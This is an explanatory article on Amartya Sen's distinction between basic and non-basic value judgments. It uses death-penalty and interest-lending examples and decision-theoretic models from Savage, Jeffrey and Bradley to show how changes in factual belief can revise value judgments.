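# Basic and non-basic value judgments, and what a change in factual belief can do to them

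## What are basic and non-basic value judgments?

A value judgment is a judgment that something is good or bad, right or wrong, or better or worse than something else. A value judgment is basic for a person if no conceivable change in their factual beliefs would lead them to revise it, and non-basic if at least one such change would. The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen drew this distinction in *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* (1967), a paper in the *Philosophical Quarterly*. He used it to argue that people can often settle a disagreement about values, or at least make progress on it, by looking into the facts.

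Suppose a woman thinks the state should keep the death penalty because she believes it deters murderers. If good evidence that it deters nobody would change her mind, her judgment is non-basic. Her neighbour also thinks the state should keep it, but because he believes murderers deserve to die. If no discovery would change his mind, his judgment is basic. Although they express the same judgment and vote the same way, new evidence on deterrence could change her vote but not his.

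### The gap between facts and values

The background to Sen's paper is a doctrine usually traced to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume: factual statements alone never entail a value judgment. One statement entails another when it is impossible for the first to be true and the second false. Take the woman's argument, set out in full:

1. Capital punishment reduces the number of murders.
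2. The state should keep any punishment that reduces the number of murders.
3. Therefore the state should keep capital punishment.

Statement 1 is a factual premise, a belief about how the world is that supports someone's value judgment. Statement 2 is itself a value judgment, and a crude one, since it would also justify torture if torture worked. The conclusion does not follow from statement 1 alone, so a person can accept that executions prevent murders and still oppose them without contradiction. The conclusion does not follow from statement 2 alone either, and Sen's argument uses this second point.

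In the twentieth century the logical empiricists, also known as logical positivists, took a more drastic position than Hume. O'Neill and Uebel (2008) set out the reasoning in *Logical Empiricism as Critical Theory?*. The empiricists held that a statement has cognitive content only if it is true by virtue of meaning or observation can check it. Value judgments are not true by virtue of meaning. If they are not disguised empirical claims either, they must concern non-natural facts, which observation cannot reach, or have no cognitive content. The empiricists took the last option, which is called non-cognitivism, the view that a value judgment does not state anything true or false.

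The logical empiricists excluded only unconditional value judgments from science, as O'Neill and Uebel point out. A conditional one, such as "If you want fewer murders, keep capital punishment," is a claim about means and ends, so evidence bears on it as it does on any other causal claim.

### Ayer, Robbins and Hare

A. J. Ayer, the English philosopher and logical positivist, applied the doctrine to the reasons people give for their moral views. Someone who wants to abolish the death penalty may mention wrongful convictions. Ayer held that such a reason supports the judgment neither logically nor scientifically. Presumably he thought that it gives no logical support because facts do not entail values, and no scientific support because evidence can only confirm or refute statements that are true or false. On this view, there is only a causal link between a fact and somebody's reaction to it.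 Ayer considered why people react favourably to some facts and unfavourably to others "a question for the sociologist". Sen quoted this remark in order to argue against it. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam reproduces the exchange, along with long passages of Sen's paper, in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002).

Lionel Robbins presented a similar view to economists in his 1932 essay on the nature and significance of their subject. He wrote that scientific analysis can often help people who disagree about means, but that when they disagree about ends, "it is a case of thy blood or mine", or else of live and let live, depending on how much the difference matters and how strong the opponents are. For example, if two people disagree about whether lending money at interest is moral, and both understand what they are talking about, Robbins saw no room for argument between them.

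The phrase has become notorious and may make Robbins sound fiercer than he was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, he explained in 1981 that he had never meant to dismiss normative questions, only to clarify the status of comparisons between people's welfare. O'Neill and Uebel also doubt that he belongs squarely with the logical empiricists, because his work had rationalist influences. In any case, Sen objected to the claim about ends, regardless of who held it or why.

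Sen started from the prescriptivism of the English philosopher R. M. Hare rather than arguing that value judgments are statements of fact. Hare held that anyone who sincerely judges "I ought to do X" must also assent to the command "Let me do X". He added that moral judgments are universalizable, so whoever calls murder wrong must call it wrong for everyone. On this account, to use Sen's example, a person who says "Capital punishment should be abolished" may only be expressing agreement with "Let us abolish capital punishment".

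Putnam thinks this was a bad place to start. A citizen can believe that the penalty should be abolished, admit that he ought to campaign against it, and still not feel like engaging in politics. Nobody would conclude that he had misunderstood his own words. The objection seems good, but it doesn't undermine the distinction between basic and non-basic judgments. The definition of that distinction doesn't depend on commands, so a person who rejects prescriptivism can still use it.

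### Sen's definition and his two examples

Sen calls a person's value judgment basic if, in the 1967 wording that Putnam quotes, "no conceivable revision of factual assumptions can make him revise the judgment". The judgment is non-basic for him if some change in his factual beliefs would lead him to revise it.

The word "conceivable" makes this a demanding standard, because the revision need not be likely and the new belief need not be true. A judgment is basic for a person if they would still hold it after every conceivable revision of their factual beliefs. A single revision that would change their mind, however far-fetched, is enough to make it non-basic.

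Sen's example of a non-basic judgment is a person's claim that a rise in national income, measured at base-year prices, indicates a better economic situation. (Measuring at base-year prices means valuing each year's output at the prices of one reference year, so that inflation alone cannot produce a rise.) Sen suggests asking this person whether he would stick to the judgment under all factual circumstances, for example if the poor were poorer and the rich a lot richer.

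Imagine a country of ten households, nine with an income of 10 and one with an income of 110. A year later the nine have 8 each and the tenth has 148. National income has risen by a tenth, from 200 to 220, while nine households in ten have lost a fifth of their income. If the person now withdraws his judgment, it was non-basic, because it depended on his assumption, perhaps unnoticed, that growth does not come at the expense of the poor. If he replies that the situation is still better, he has shown only that this particular revision does not change his judgment, and another might.

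Sen's example of a judgment that can be basic is the one against killing. If a person would not regard killing a human being as justifiable in any factual situation, then not killing is a basic value judgment in that person's system. Sen does not claim that the prohibition is basic for people in general. It is non-basic for anyone who would accept killing an attacker to save a child. The economist Amiya Kumar Bagchi, in *Recognition of complexity leads to humane solutions* (1999), summarises Sen as holding that few value judgments are as basic as "thou shalt not kill", which omits the reference to a particular person. A strict pacifist and an army chaplain may both say that killing is wrong, but the judgment may be basic only for the pacifist.

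Whether a value judgment is basic depends on the person who holds it, so there is no single list of basic value judgments.

### Revised beliefs and imagined circumstances

Sen returned to these questions in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), his book on how a society can reach decisions from the differing preferences of its members; Bagchi refers the reader to its fifth and ninth chapters. It matters which question decides whether a judgment is basic, and the 1967 passage contains two candidates. The definition is about whether a person would give up the judgment if she came to believe something different about the facts, while the examples are about whether she means it to apply in every situation.

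The answers usually agree, but they can differ. A woman might hold that nobody may kill in any circumstances, because she believes that God forbids killing. She exempts no situation, so if basicness depends on the circumstances that a judgment is meant to cover, hers is basic. But suppose she would drop the prohibition if she lost her faith. Then it is non-basic by the definition, since her belief in God is a belief about how the world is. Treating God's non-existence as one more circumstance would make the answers agree only by bringing back the question about revised beliefs. She has probably never considered whether her prohibition covers that circumstance, so to find out we would have to ask what she would think if she came to believe that God does not exist.

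Conversely, a person's judgment may not cover all circumstances even though no change of belief has so far made him give it up. Suppose a man says that people should keep their promises, but has never meant this to include promises that would lead to somebody's death. When he is told that a life is at stake, he doesn't revise his judgment, because he was not talking about cases like that.

If a judgment were basic whenever its holder intended it to cover all circumstances, people could make almost any judgment basic by writing the exceptions into it, since they have some authority over what they mean. For example, "The state should keep capital punishment wherever it deters murder" applies in all circumstances, in the sense that its condition specifies in advance where the state should keep the punishment. Someone who learned that executions never deter anyone could still hold this judgment,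 although no country would then satisfy the condition. But if they cared only about deterrence, they would give up the shorter judgment, "The state should keep capital punishment". When people say what they would think after a change in their beliefs, they are making a prediction about themselves, and they can be wrong. The definition by revisions of belief is therefore more useful for finding out how new information would affect an opinion.

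### What "basic" does not mean

In ordinary English, calling a value "basic" suggests that it is fundamental, weighty and beyond dispute. Sen's term implies none of this, and most of the mistakes people make with it come from reading it in the ordinary sense.

Sen distinguished basic judgments from what he called compulsive ones. A compulsive judgment in favour of X over Y commits its holder to choosing X, whatever the reasons for choosing Y. A non-compulsive judgment commits its holder to choosing X only if they also deny every value judgment that would give a reason for choosing Y. For example, I can call one coat nicer than another without committing myself to buying it, because it may cost too much. Putnam explains that compulsiveness concerns whether other reasons can defeat the step from the judgment to the choice, while basicness concerns whether the judgment itself is open to revision.

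The two distinctions are therefore independent. A man might hold that the state must never execute anyone, whatever the reasons in favour, purely because he believes that courts cannot avoid convicting innocent people. His judgment is compulsive because it settles the choice for him while he holds it, but it is non-basic because he would change his mind if he came to believe that courts were infallible. "Suffering is bad" may be basic but non-compulsive, since its holder might keep it whatever the facts and still let other considerations outweigh it every day. Sen made a similar point about utilitarianism, the family of theories on which the right choice is the one that produces the most welfare. Putnam reports that, on Sen's analysis, the better-known versions in their compulsive forms are best understood as non-basic.

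Importance does not make a judgment basic either. Ng (1981) defends welfarism, the view that only the welfare of sentient beings ultimately matters, and treats the prohibition of torture and the protection of personal liberty as non-basic value judgments. On this account, we keep such principles because applying them consistently prevents long-run damage to people's attitudes and to social harmony, which would reduce welfare. One may well reject this explanation of why torture is wrong, but a person who accepted it would hold one of the most important principles there is because of a belief about consequences. A basic judgment can also be trivial. Somebody might think it very slightly better, other things being equal, for a garden to be symmetrical, and no information would change that.

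How confident someone is in a value judgment does not settle whether it is basic. The woman who supports capital punishment for its deterrent effect may be completely certain of her view, but her certainty depends on her factual belief about deterrence. Someone else may be unsure whether wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and know that no experiment will help him decide. If he leans towards thinking that they do, his judgment could be basic even though it is hesitant. He might abandon it next year after reading some philosophy, or after a change of heart that he cannot explain. Sen's definition rules out only revision in response to new factual beliefs, so a basic judgment need not be permanent.

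A value judgment can be universal, in either of two senses, without being basic. In Hare's sense, a judgment is universal if it applies to everyone alike. "Nobody should lend at interest" is universal in this sense, but a person may hold it only because he believes that interest ruins the poor. In the everyday sense, a judgment is universal if everyone shares it. Practically everyone agrees that cities should keep lead out of the drinking water, but nearly all of them would stop caring about this if lead turned out to be harmless.

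Basic value judgments are more easily confused with judgments of intrinsic value. Something has intrinsic value if it is good in itself, and instrumental value if it is good for what it leads to. Judgments of instrumental value are normally non-basic, because they normally depend on beliefs about causes and effects, but judgments of intrinsic value can be non-basic too. For example, a man might believe that a particular prisoner should die because he committed a murder and deserves it. The man thinks the execution is good in itself, but his judgment rests on the factual premise that the prisoner committed the murder. If he learns that the police arrested the wrong man, he will give up the judgment at once.

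### How facts can count against a value judgment

Sen used this distinction to answer Ayer. An opponent can dispute a non-basic value judgment scientifically, by disputing its factual premises. If a woman favours capital punishment for the sake of deterrence, her critic can compare murder rates before and after abolition, argue about whether the comparison is fair, and produce better data. If she comes to accept that there is no deterrent effect, she has a reason to abandon her judgment, and she can see that it is a reason. Sen wrote that one could claim there is no factual method of disputing a value judgment only if it is basic to the person who holds it.

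Sen also argued that hardly anyone has only basic value judgments. Someone who did would not need to know any facts to answer the moral questions he could answer at all. He would not have to ask what a medicine does before deciding whether doctors should prescribe it, or what a prisoner had done before deciding whether to release him. Sen remarked that such people seem to be rare.

Ayer might reply that the critic and the woman are then arguing about murder rates, not values. He would be right about their argument, but this does not defend his position on reasons. The woman gave up her original value judgment because she learned that something she had relied on was false. A sociologist could describe this as a change in her reactions, but that description would not distinguish losing a belief because of evidence from losing it because of a blow to the head.

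Sen's argument up to this point does not require him to deny Hume's claim that value judgments cannot be deduced from factual propositions alone. Bagchi reads the 1967 paper as disputing that claim, but the passages Putnam quotes do not support this reading. In the argument about deterrence, the value premise, that the state should keep punishments which reduce murder, does not change. New evidence removes the factual premise, and the conclusion loses its support. O'Neill and Uebel describe the early Sen more accurately, as accepting non-cognitivism but denying that it makes rational argument about values impossible. Putnam even says that Hans Reichenbach, whom he considers a greater logical positivist than Ayer, could have agreed with Sen up to this point. Reichenbach allowed for rational discussion of what a person's basic imperatives entail.

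The logical empiricists already allowed for conditional judgments, and the reply adds that people seldom state their conditions. "The state should keep capital punishment" has no "if" in it, so it looks like the kind of unconditional judgment that Ayer and Robbins said evidence could not test. One has to question the person who makes it to find out that it depends on a belief about deterrence.

It is not always clear what counts as a factual premise. Sen analyses the sentence "Capital punishment is barbarous" as agreement with a command plus a description of the practice as having features usually associated with barbarity. Putnam objects that a whole society can fail to see that something is barbarous, so the word cannot just report what people usually associate with barbarity. He concludes that such words describe and evaluate together, and that the two cannot be separated. If he is right,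 then when a person opposes executions because they are barbarous, it is unclear whether someone who argues that they are not is correcting a factual assumption or contesting a value. The deterrence case avoids this problem because people who disagree entirely about the death penalty can count murders in the same way.

The two sides in Robbins's example of lending at interest may disagree about facts rather than ends. One side may condemn interest because it thinks poor borrowers are driven deeper into debt, and the other may defend interest because it thinks nobody would lend to the poor otherwise. Sen objected that Robbins had simply assumed both sides' judgments were basic, when it is not clear how anyone could establish that about either.

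## How does a change in factual belief change a value judgment?

In the disputes about deterrence and lending at interest, people judge a practice by its consequences, so they may change their minds when they learn that those consequences are different from what they believed. Facts can also bear on a value judgment in ways that have little to do with consequences.

### Four ways for a judgment to depend on a fact

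In the most familiar case, a change in factual belief changes how much someone values a means to an end. Suppose Miriam wants a flu vaccination only because she does not want flu. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calculates the vaccination's value to her by multiplying how much she values avoiding flu by how much she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk. If avoiding flu is worth 50 to her and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, the vaccination is worth 50 × 0.06 = 3. If she then learns that the vaccine does not work against this year's virus, its value to her drops to zero, although she dislikes flu as much as before.

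Such chains can be long. De Font-Reaulx quotes Hume's example of a man who exercises for his health, and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but cannot say why he hates pain. If the man learns that his exercises are making him ill, he loses his reason for doing them.

A fact can also determine whether a case falls under a concept that a person already uses in moral judgments. Imagine a cook who thinks it is wrong to cause an animal serious pain for a slightly better dinner, but boils lobsters alive because he believes they feel nothing. If he comes to believe that they feel pain, he will judge the boiling wrong because he already thinks it is wrong to cause such pain for that reason. Facts matter in this way even to people who follow strict rules and ignore consequences. For example, someone who thinks she must never break a promise has to know what she promised in order to tell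 whether an act would break it.

Feasibility matters because people usually judge an option against its alternatives. A man might prefer locking up the most dangerous murderers for life to executing them, yet support capital punishment because he thinks no prison can hold them. If he learns that some prisons can, he will support life imprisonment instead, without thinking any worse of executions than before. Feasibility can also affect what people think they ought to do. A councillor who says the city ought to house every homeless person by December may withdraw that claim when she learns that nobody can build homes so fast, and still think that housing everyone by then would be a very good thing.

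Some practices make sense only if a certain factual claim is true. A village might carry the bones of its founder through the streets every year, and a man there might think it would be shameful to stop, though he doesn't see the procession as a means to anything. If a laboratory then finds that the bones are a goat's, he loses his reason for the procession, because there is nobody for it to honour. He need not conclude that the procession is bad. Punishment also presupposes certain facts, for example that the offender could control what he did.

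### A model with credences

The same arithmetic can represent all these cases. Let A and B be two options, such as keeping capital punishment and abolishing it. List the states that the world might be in, so that exactly one of them obtains. For each state s, let p(s) be the person's credence in it, which is how probable they take it to be on a scale from 0 to 1. Let d(s) be how much better they think A is than B if s obtains, with a negative number if A is worse. The person judges A better than B when

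Σ p(s) × d(s) > 0,

or in words, when the average of d over all the states, weighted by credence, is positive.

This is a compressed version of the decision theory that the American statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, Savage's states are features of the world that the agent does not control, and each act has an outcome in each state. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of its state. Subtracting the expected utility of B from that of A gives the sum above, where d(s) is the utility of A's outcome in state s minus the utility of B's.

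In this model, p reflects the person's beliefs and d reflects their values, so a purely factual correction changes only p. The judgment that A is better survives every possible set of credences if and only if d is positive in every state. If d is zero or negative in some state, the person could become certain of that state. The sum would then equal d in that state, so the person would no longer judge A better. If d is positive in every state, the sum is a weighted average of positive numbers, so it stays positive whatever the person believes.

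In a fictional example, Ruth values keeping capital punishment, compared with abolishing it, at +5 if it deters murderers and −3 if it does not. If her credence in deterrence is p, the expected value of keeping it is 5p − 3(1 − p), or 8p − 3, which is positive when p is above 0.375. At first her credence is 0.6, so the expected value is +1.8 and she supports the penalty. She then reads studies that lower her credence to 0.2, so the expected value falls to −1.4 and she opposes it. Ruth still thinks that keeping the penalty would be better by 5 if it deterred murderers, and none of her values in the model have changed. Someone who saw only how she voted could not tell whether her beliefs or her values had changed. Similarly, de Font-Reaulx notes that a shopper who picks up a can of anchovies may want anchovies or may think it contains tuna.

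Daniel rates keeping the death penalty at −1 if it deters and −6 if it does not. He thinks saving lives makes executions less bad, but never enough to justify them. His average lies between −6 and −1 at every credence, so no evidence about deterrence will persuade him to support the penalty.

Suppose we add a third state to the two on the list, in which an execution prevents a mass killing, perhaps because the prisoner's followers will keep taking hostages as long as he is alive. Daniel values keeping the penalty at +40 in this state. If his credence in it is q and he puts the rest on "does not deter", the sum is 40q − 6(1 − q), and he favors keeping the penalty when q is above about 0.13. If he puts the rest on "deters" instead, the sum is 40q − (1 − q), and he changes sides at about 0.024. So evidence about deterrence, which could never change Daniel's mind by itself, affects how much evidence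 of an impending massacre it would take to change it. The test for survival covers only the states on the list, so when Daniel's opposition passed it, that showed only that his opposition survives any change in his credences between the first two states.

### Jeffrey's averages

"Executions deter murderers" is a very incomplete description of a world. Among other things, it leaves open how many lives they save and whether some of the people executed are innocent. Ruth's +5 must therefore combine her views of many different possibilities. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey built his decision theory, which he presented in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), around this point. If X and Y cannot both be true, he required that

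v(X or Y) = [v(X) × p(X) + v(Y) × p(Y)] / p(X or Y),

where v is desirability and p is probability. The desirability of a proposition is thus an average over the different ways in which it could be true, weighted by how likely each of them is if the proposition is true. Only a complete description of the world could have a desirability that does not depend on probabilities. The mathematician Ethan Bolker, who helped Jeffrey develop the theory, proved its main theorem on the assumption that there are no complete descriptions, because one can always make a proposition more specific.

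Suppose Ruth's +5 for the penalty with deterrence combines a value of +7 if the courts never convict an innocent person of murder and −3 if they sometimes do. Her credence that they never do is 0.8, and 7 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 5. After several exonerations, that credence falls to 0.4, and the +5 becomes 7 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 = +1. If her −3 for the penalty without deterrence is unchanged, she now needs a credence in deterrence above 0.75 to support the penalty. At 0.6, she opposes it. An observer who knew only about the two original states, deterrence and no deterrence, would think her values had changed, although only her belief about the courts had.

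The weights in Jeffrey's average also depend on the option under consideration, which matters when the option affects which state obtains. Suppose an opponent of capital punishment values many murders at −10 and the executions themselves at −2. If few murders have a probability of 0.9 with the penalty and 0.4 without it, keeping it scores −2 − 10 × 0.1 = −3 and abolishing it scores −10 × 0.6 = −6, so by his own values he should support it. If he instead compared the options within each state, "few murders" and "many murders", he would find keeping the penalty worse by 2 in both and wrongly conclude that he should oppose it whatever his credences. That reasoning uses dominance, the principle that one should choose an option that is better in every state, and one section of Jeffrey's book is titled "Dominance, and a Fallacy". The simple model avoids the mistake as long as its states are things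 that the choice does not influence, such as whether murderers respond to the threat of execution.

### How a change of belief spreads

Jeffrey wrote little about how preferences should change when beliefs do. Richard Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, extended Jeffrey's theory to cover such changes and distinguishes two kinds. In the first, a person comes to expect a different outcome from an option. Bradley imagines that a friend invites him to lunch and will serve either pizza, which he likes, or lasagne, which he strongly dislikes. When his wife reminds him that they had lasagne last time, he becomes certain that it will be pizza and finds the invitation much more attractive. Evidence about deterrence affects Ruth in the same way.

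In the other way, the fact makes the option better or worse even if the two are unconnected. Bradley has hay fever and wants his friend to serve lunch indoors, until he finds that the pollen count is low. Eating outside doesn't affect the pollen count, but it is more pleasant when the count is low. Similarly, evidence that prisons are secure can make someone who worries about escapes more favorable to abolishing the death penalty. Abolition is a better idea if prisons are secure, even though it doesn't make them more secure.

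Bradley gives a formula that covers both. Suppose that the person's credences shift among some states A₁, A₂ and so on. If v is the old desirability and q the new probability, the new desirability of an option X is

Σ v(X and Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ given X) − k.

The number k measures how much better the world has turned out than the person expected, and is negative if it has turned out worse. Since k is the same for every option, it doesn't affect which of two options the person prefers. If neither option affects how likely the states are, the difference between their new desirabilities equals the sum in the simple model.

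The formula depends on a condition that Bradley calls the rigidity of conditional preference. What a person prefers on the supposition that some state obtains must stay the same when that state becomes more or less probable. For example, a guest prefers to bring white wine if the hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. He phones, learns that they are serving fish, and brings white, acting on a preference he already had. Bradley proves that, given this condition and some standard axioms, a consistent person must revise their preferences by generalised conditioning, the rule from which Bradley derives the formula.

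The condition can fail, and Bradley does not claim to have shown that rationality requires it. It can fail when the way someone learns a fact affects them independently of the fact itself, as when they discover a snake in the house by stepping on it. Similarly, a witness at an execution who sees the prisoner take ten minutes to die might feel a horror that reading about it would not have produced. The formula covers only the effect of the information. It also does not cover changes of taste, which Bradley sets aside. Two of the three models in another of his articles, *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, likewise keep a person's fundamental desires fixed.

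Even when the condition holds, it can be hard to predict how a new fact will affect someone's preferences, because people draw further conclusions from it. In another of Bradley's examples, friends invite him to the seaside. He declines because they will want to go sailing, and he would rather stay at home than sail. Then he hears on the radio that the waves are too high for boats, and wants to go after all. But his friends have probably heard the news too and changed their plans, and he does not want to be there alone, so he stays at home.

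### What the model leaves out

Few people could say whether they value something at −3 or −4. Bradley suggests representing someone with less definite opinions by a set of probability and desirability functions. If we replace Ruth's −3 with a range from −2 to −4, the credence at which she changes sides lies between 0.29 and 0.44. The move from 0.6 to 0.2 still takes her from support to opposition, but at 0.35 she has no settled view. Grüne-Yanoff, in *Preference change and conservatism*, criticises Bradley's model for being unrealistic and for disregarding information about where a person's preferences are incomplete.

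People may not weigh possibilities by their probabilities either. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no assignment of utilities to these sums makes both preferences maximise expected utility. If Ruth thought like this about executions, her turning point would not be 0.375. The condition for surviving every credence would still be right, because it requires only that someone who prefers A in every state prefers A overall, and that someone who is certain of a state judges as they would in that state.

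Absolute prohibitions are a more serious problem. Suppose a woman holds that the state must never execute anyone, whatever the benefits. No finite negative value can represent her view, because a large enough benefit would outweigh it. If an execution counted as minus a million, for example, a benefit of two million would justify it. Expected utility theory also normally includes an axiom called continuity, which implies that a person would accept a small enough risk of any outcome, however bad, for even a modest prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people reject this when the bad outcome is their own death, although they would cross a road, at a small risk of being killed, to pick up a $10 bill.

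A value of minus infinity does not work either. Abolishing the death penalty leaves a tiny chance that a later government will bring it back and execute somebody. Multiplying minus infinity by any positive probability gives minus infinity, so keeping and abolishing the penalty would both come out infinitely bad, and the model could not rank them. If the model instead compared options first by how likely they are to violate the prohibition, and used everything else only to break ties, everything else would rarely matter, because two options hardly ever carry exactly the same risk.

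It seems better to treat the prohibition as a filter. The person first discards every option with too great a risk of doing what is forbidden, then compares the rest in the ordinary way. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) defends a theory of this general type, Filtered Maximization, which assigns a separate "duty value" to outcomes and uses it to filter out acts. Barrington explains that absolutists need something other than a single scale of value because they want to say that good consequences can justify a small risk of violating a duty but not a large one. On a single scale, if some amount of good outweighs the small risk, a larger amount should, it seems, outweigh the large one.

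With a filter, facts still matter, but their effect changes abruptly at a threshold. Suppose a judge would never approve an execution if the chance that the prisoner is innocent is above 1%. At 3% she refuses, regardless of how many murders it would deter. If new DNA evidence brings the chance down to 0.1%, the execution passes the filter and deterrence becomes relevant. But with a fixed limit, she would have to reject as a policy some executions that she would approve case by case. A hundred executions with an independent 0.5% risk each would all pass, but the chance of killing at least one innocent person among the hundred is about 39%.

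The woman who forbids all executions does not have this difficulty, since her filter removes every possible execution. Daniel would change sides at a credence of 0.13 in the mass killing, but she would not change even at 0.99. Her prohibition may still be non-basic, since a change in her beliefs about the courts, for instance, could remove the filter itself.

### Degrees of dependence on facts

A judgment is non-basic in Sen's sense if even a far-fetched change in factual belief would lead someone to revise it, so non-basic judgments differ greatly in how likely they are to change. Someone who thinks it is fine to boil shrimp might change her mind after reading about their nervous systems. Her judgment that it is fine to eat carrots is also non-basic, because she would stop eating them if she came to believe that they suffer terribly, but there is no reason to expect her to give them up.

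One measure of the difference is how strong the evidence would have to be. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Under Bayes' rule, a person who learns something should multiply their odds by how many times as likely the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. Ruth's credence of 0.6 in deterrence corresponds to odds of 1.5, and her turning point of 0.375 to odds of 0.6. She therefore needs evidence 2.5 times as likely if executions do not deter as if they do, which one good study might provide. If she had started at 0.95, with odds of 19, she would need evidence about 32 times as likely. If Daniel has a credence of 0.001 in the mass killing and puts the rest on "does not deter", he needs evidence about 150 times as likely if the threat is real as if it is not.

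This measure depends on what the person believes now as well as on what they value. Ruth has the same values at a credence of 0.6 as at 0.95, but she is much easier to persuade at 0.6. The measure also depends on how much is at stake. If Daniel valued preventing the massacre at +40,000 instead of +40, he would change sides at a credence of about 0.00015, so a rumour might be enough to persuade him. This doesn't show that he should change sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists, as one difficulty of applying expected utility to ethics, the implausible weight it can give to small probabilities of enormous outcomes.

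Correcting one factual belief may also have no visible effect on a judgment that depends on several. Suppose a man values keeping the death penalty at −3 in itself, adds 5 if it deters murderers and adds 4 if it saves the state money. He is certain that it does both, so his total is +6. If he learns only that it does not deter anyone, his total falls to +1, and if he learns only that it costs more than imprisonment, it falls to +2. He still supports the death penalty in either case. He changes his mind only if he learns both, which brings his total to −3. A critic who corrected just one of his beliefs might therefore wrongly conclude that the facts made no difference to him.

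## Can any value judgment be shown to be basic?

Sen argued in 1967 that if a person keeps a value judgment after a critic corrects one of their factual beliefs, this is never enough to show that the judgment is basic. Putnam quotes him as saying that "some value judgments are demonstrably non-basic, but no value judgment is demonstrably basic".

### Sen's two tests

One example is enough to show that a judgment is non-basic. If someone judges that a rise in national income means a better economic situation, but would withdraw that judgment if the poor got poorer, the judgment is non-basic.

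To show that a judgment is basic, one would have to rule out every change in factual belief that might change the holder's mind. Sen considered two ways to do this. The first is to ask the holder whether anything would change her mind. Nobody has considered all the alternative factual circumstances, so even if she sincerely answers "Nothing would", her answer covers only those she has thought of. The second is to put hypothetical facts to her, including facts that everyone knows to be false, and see whether she keeps her judgment each time. This never establishes that the judgment is basic, because there is always another hypothesis to try, but Sen allowed that it can show the judgment to be "not non-basic in any obviously relevant way". For example, a woman might oppose executions even if they deterred murderers, cost nothing and never killed an innocent person. Her opponents would then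 have little reason to expect that a fourth fact will persuade her, though there may be one.

Facts can matter in combination, so a thorough questioner would have to test combinations of them. The man who supported the death penalty both for deterrence and for its savings kept his view when he lost one of those beliefs and gave it up when he lost both. Thirty yes-or-no questions of fact have 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible sets of answers, and asking somebody about one set every second would take 34 years. Even then, the thirty questions might omit the fact that matters, as happened with Daniel until we added a third state.

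Another approach is to trace a person's reasons backwards. In Sen's example, someone says that the government should not raise the money supply more than in proportion to national output, because he accepts a theory that doing so causes inflation. If a critic disputes the theory, the person may fall back on a more fundamental judgment, that the government should do nothing that leads to inflation. That judgment may also depend on a factual belief, perhaps that inflation ruins pensioners, so the questioning can continue. Sen wrote that one might hope to reach some basic judgments in the end. But the questioner would observe only that the person had stopped giving reasons, which could be because his judgment depends on no fact or because he has never noticed the fact on which it depends.

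The same asymmetry appears in science, where one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans proves it. In *The Scope and Structure of Welfare Economics*, a draft textbook chapter, Dutta and Pattanaik (2003) compare arguments about value judgments with the philosopher Karl Popper's account of how scientists test universal claims. A critic derives a consequence from someone's principle and asks whether that person can accept it. If so, the critic tries another consequence. However many the person accepts, a later one may still make them abandon or modify the principle.

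In the model with credences, a person who thinks A better than B in every state will prefer A whatever evidence she gets. This result resembles a mathematical proof about infinitely many numbers, since it covers all possible evidence without checking each case. But to apply it, we would have to know how she compares A and B in every state, which is what the questioner was trying to find out.

Sen's claim that no value judgment is demonstrably basic is therefore true, but partly because "demonstrably" sets such a high standard. We can't demonstrate in this sense that all swans are white either, but evidence can make a universal claim more or less probable. Similarly, we can have good reason to believe a judgment is basic if someone still holds it after considering questions that were likely to make them give it up. A pacifist who still rejects violence after considering an attacker about to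 kill a child gives us more evidence than one who has considered only wars of conquest.

### Taking interest, and utilitarianism

Robbins's claim that there is no room for argument about the morality of taking interest holds only if the judgments on both sides are basic. If only one is, evidence could still change the other person's mind. Sen thought it unrealistic to suppose that judgments on such a specific subject are basic for everybody.

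A moneylender and a preacher who disagree about charging interest might go through the evidence on how many borrowers default, and on what happens to poor families where nobody will lend to them, without either changing his mind. An observer may then suspect that they disagree about ends. But suppose the preacher condemns all interest because of one verse of scripture, and a scholar shows him that the word translated as "interest" meant only extortionate interest. He may give up his judgment because of a fact about an ancient language, which an economist would probably not have thought to raise.

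Robbins could reply that he claimed only that scientific analysis cannot settle a disagreement if it is really about ends. Sen's objection does not refute that claim. However, anyone who wants to use it to end a particular discussion has to know that the disagreement is about ends, and neither of Sen's tests can establish this.

Putnam reports Sen's conclusion that compulsive forms of utilitarianism are best read as non-basic, but not his argument for it. An example shows how such an argument could go. Suppose there are ten loaves for ten hungry people. Nine of them would each get 20 units of welfare from a loaf, while the tenth gets 50 from every loaf he eats, however many he has had. Sharing the bread equally produces 9 × 20 + 50 = 230 units, and giving it all to the tenth person produces 500, so a compulsive utilitarian must let the other nine go hungry. If a utilitarian would abandon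 the principle on coming to believe that such people existed, she holds it partly because she thinks that people's capacities for welfare are roughly similar, so the principle is non-basic for her.

She could instead adopt the non-compulsive judgment that greater welfare always counts in an option's favour. The loaves example does not refute this judgment, because she can say that the 500 units count in favour of feeding only one person but that fairness counts for more. A compulsive judgment is easier to refute, because a single case in which some other reason should prevail is enough. This may be why Sen's conclusion concerns the compulsive forms.

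### Judgments that seem basic by definition

"Wrongful killing is wrong" looks like a counterexample to Sen's claim. Nobody who understands the sentence could give it up because of a discovery about the world, and one can show this from the meaning of "wrongful", without having to ask anyone.

The best reply is to concede the example and limit Sen's claim to judgments that distinguish between things people might actually do, which makes the claim more plausible. The example is true because of its meaning, like "All bachelors are unmarried", and it does not condemn any particular killing, so a pacifist and an executioner can both accept it. "Murder is wrong" is trivial in the same way if "murder" means wrongful killing. If "murder" means unlawful killing, a person might reject the judgment after learning what some tyrant's laws forbade.

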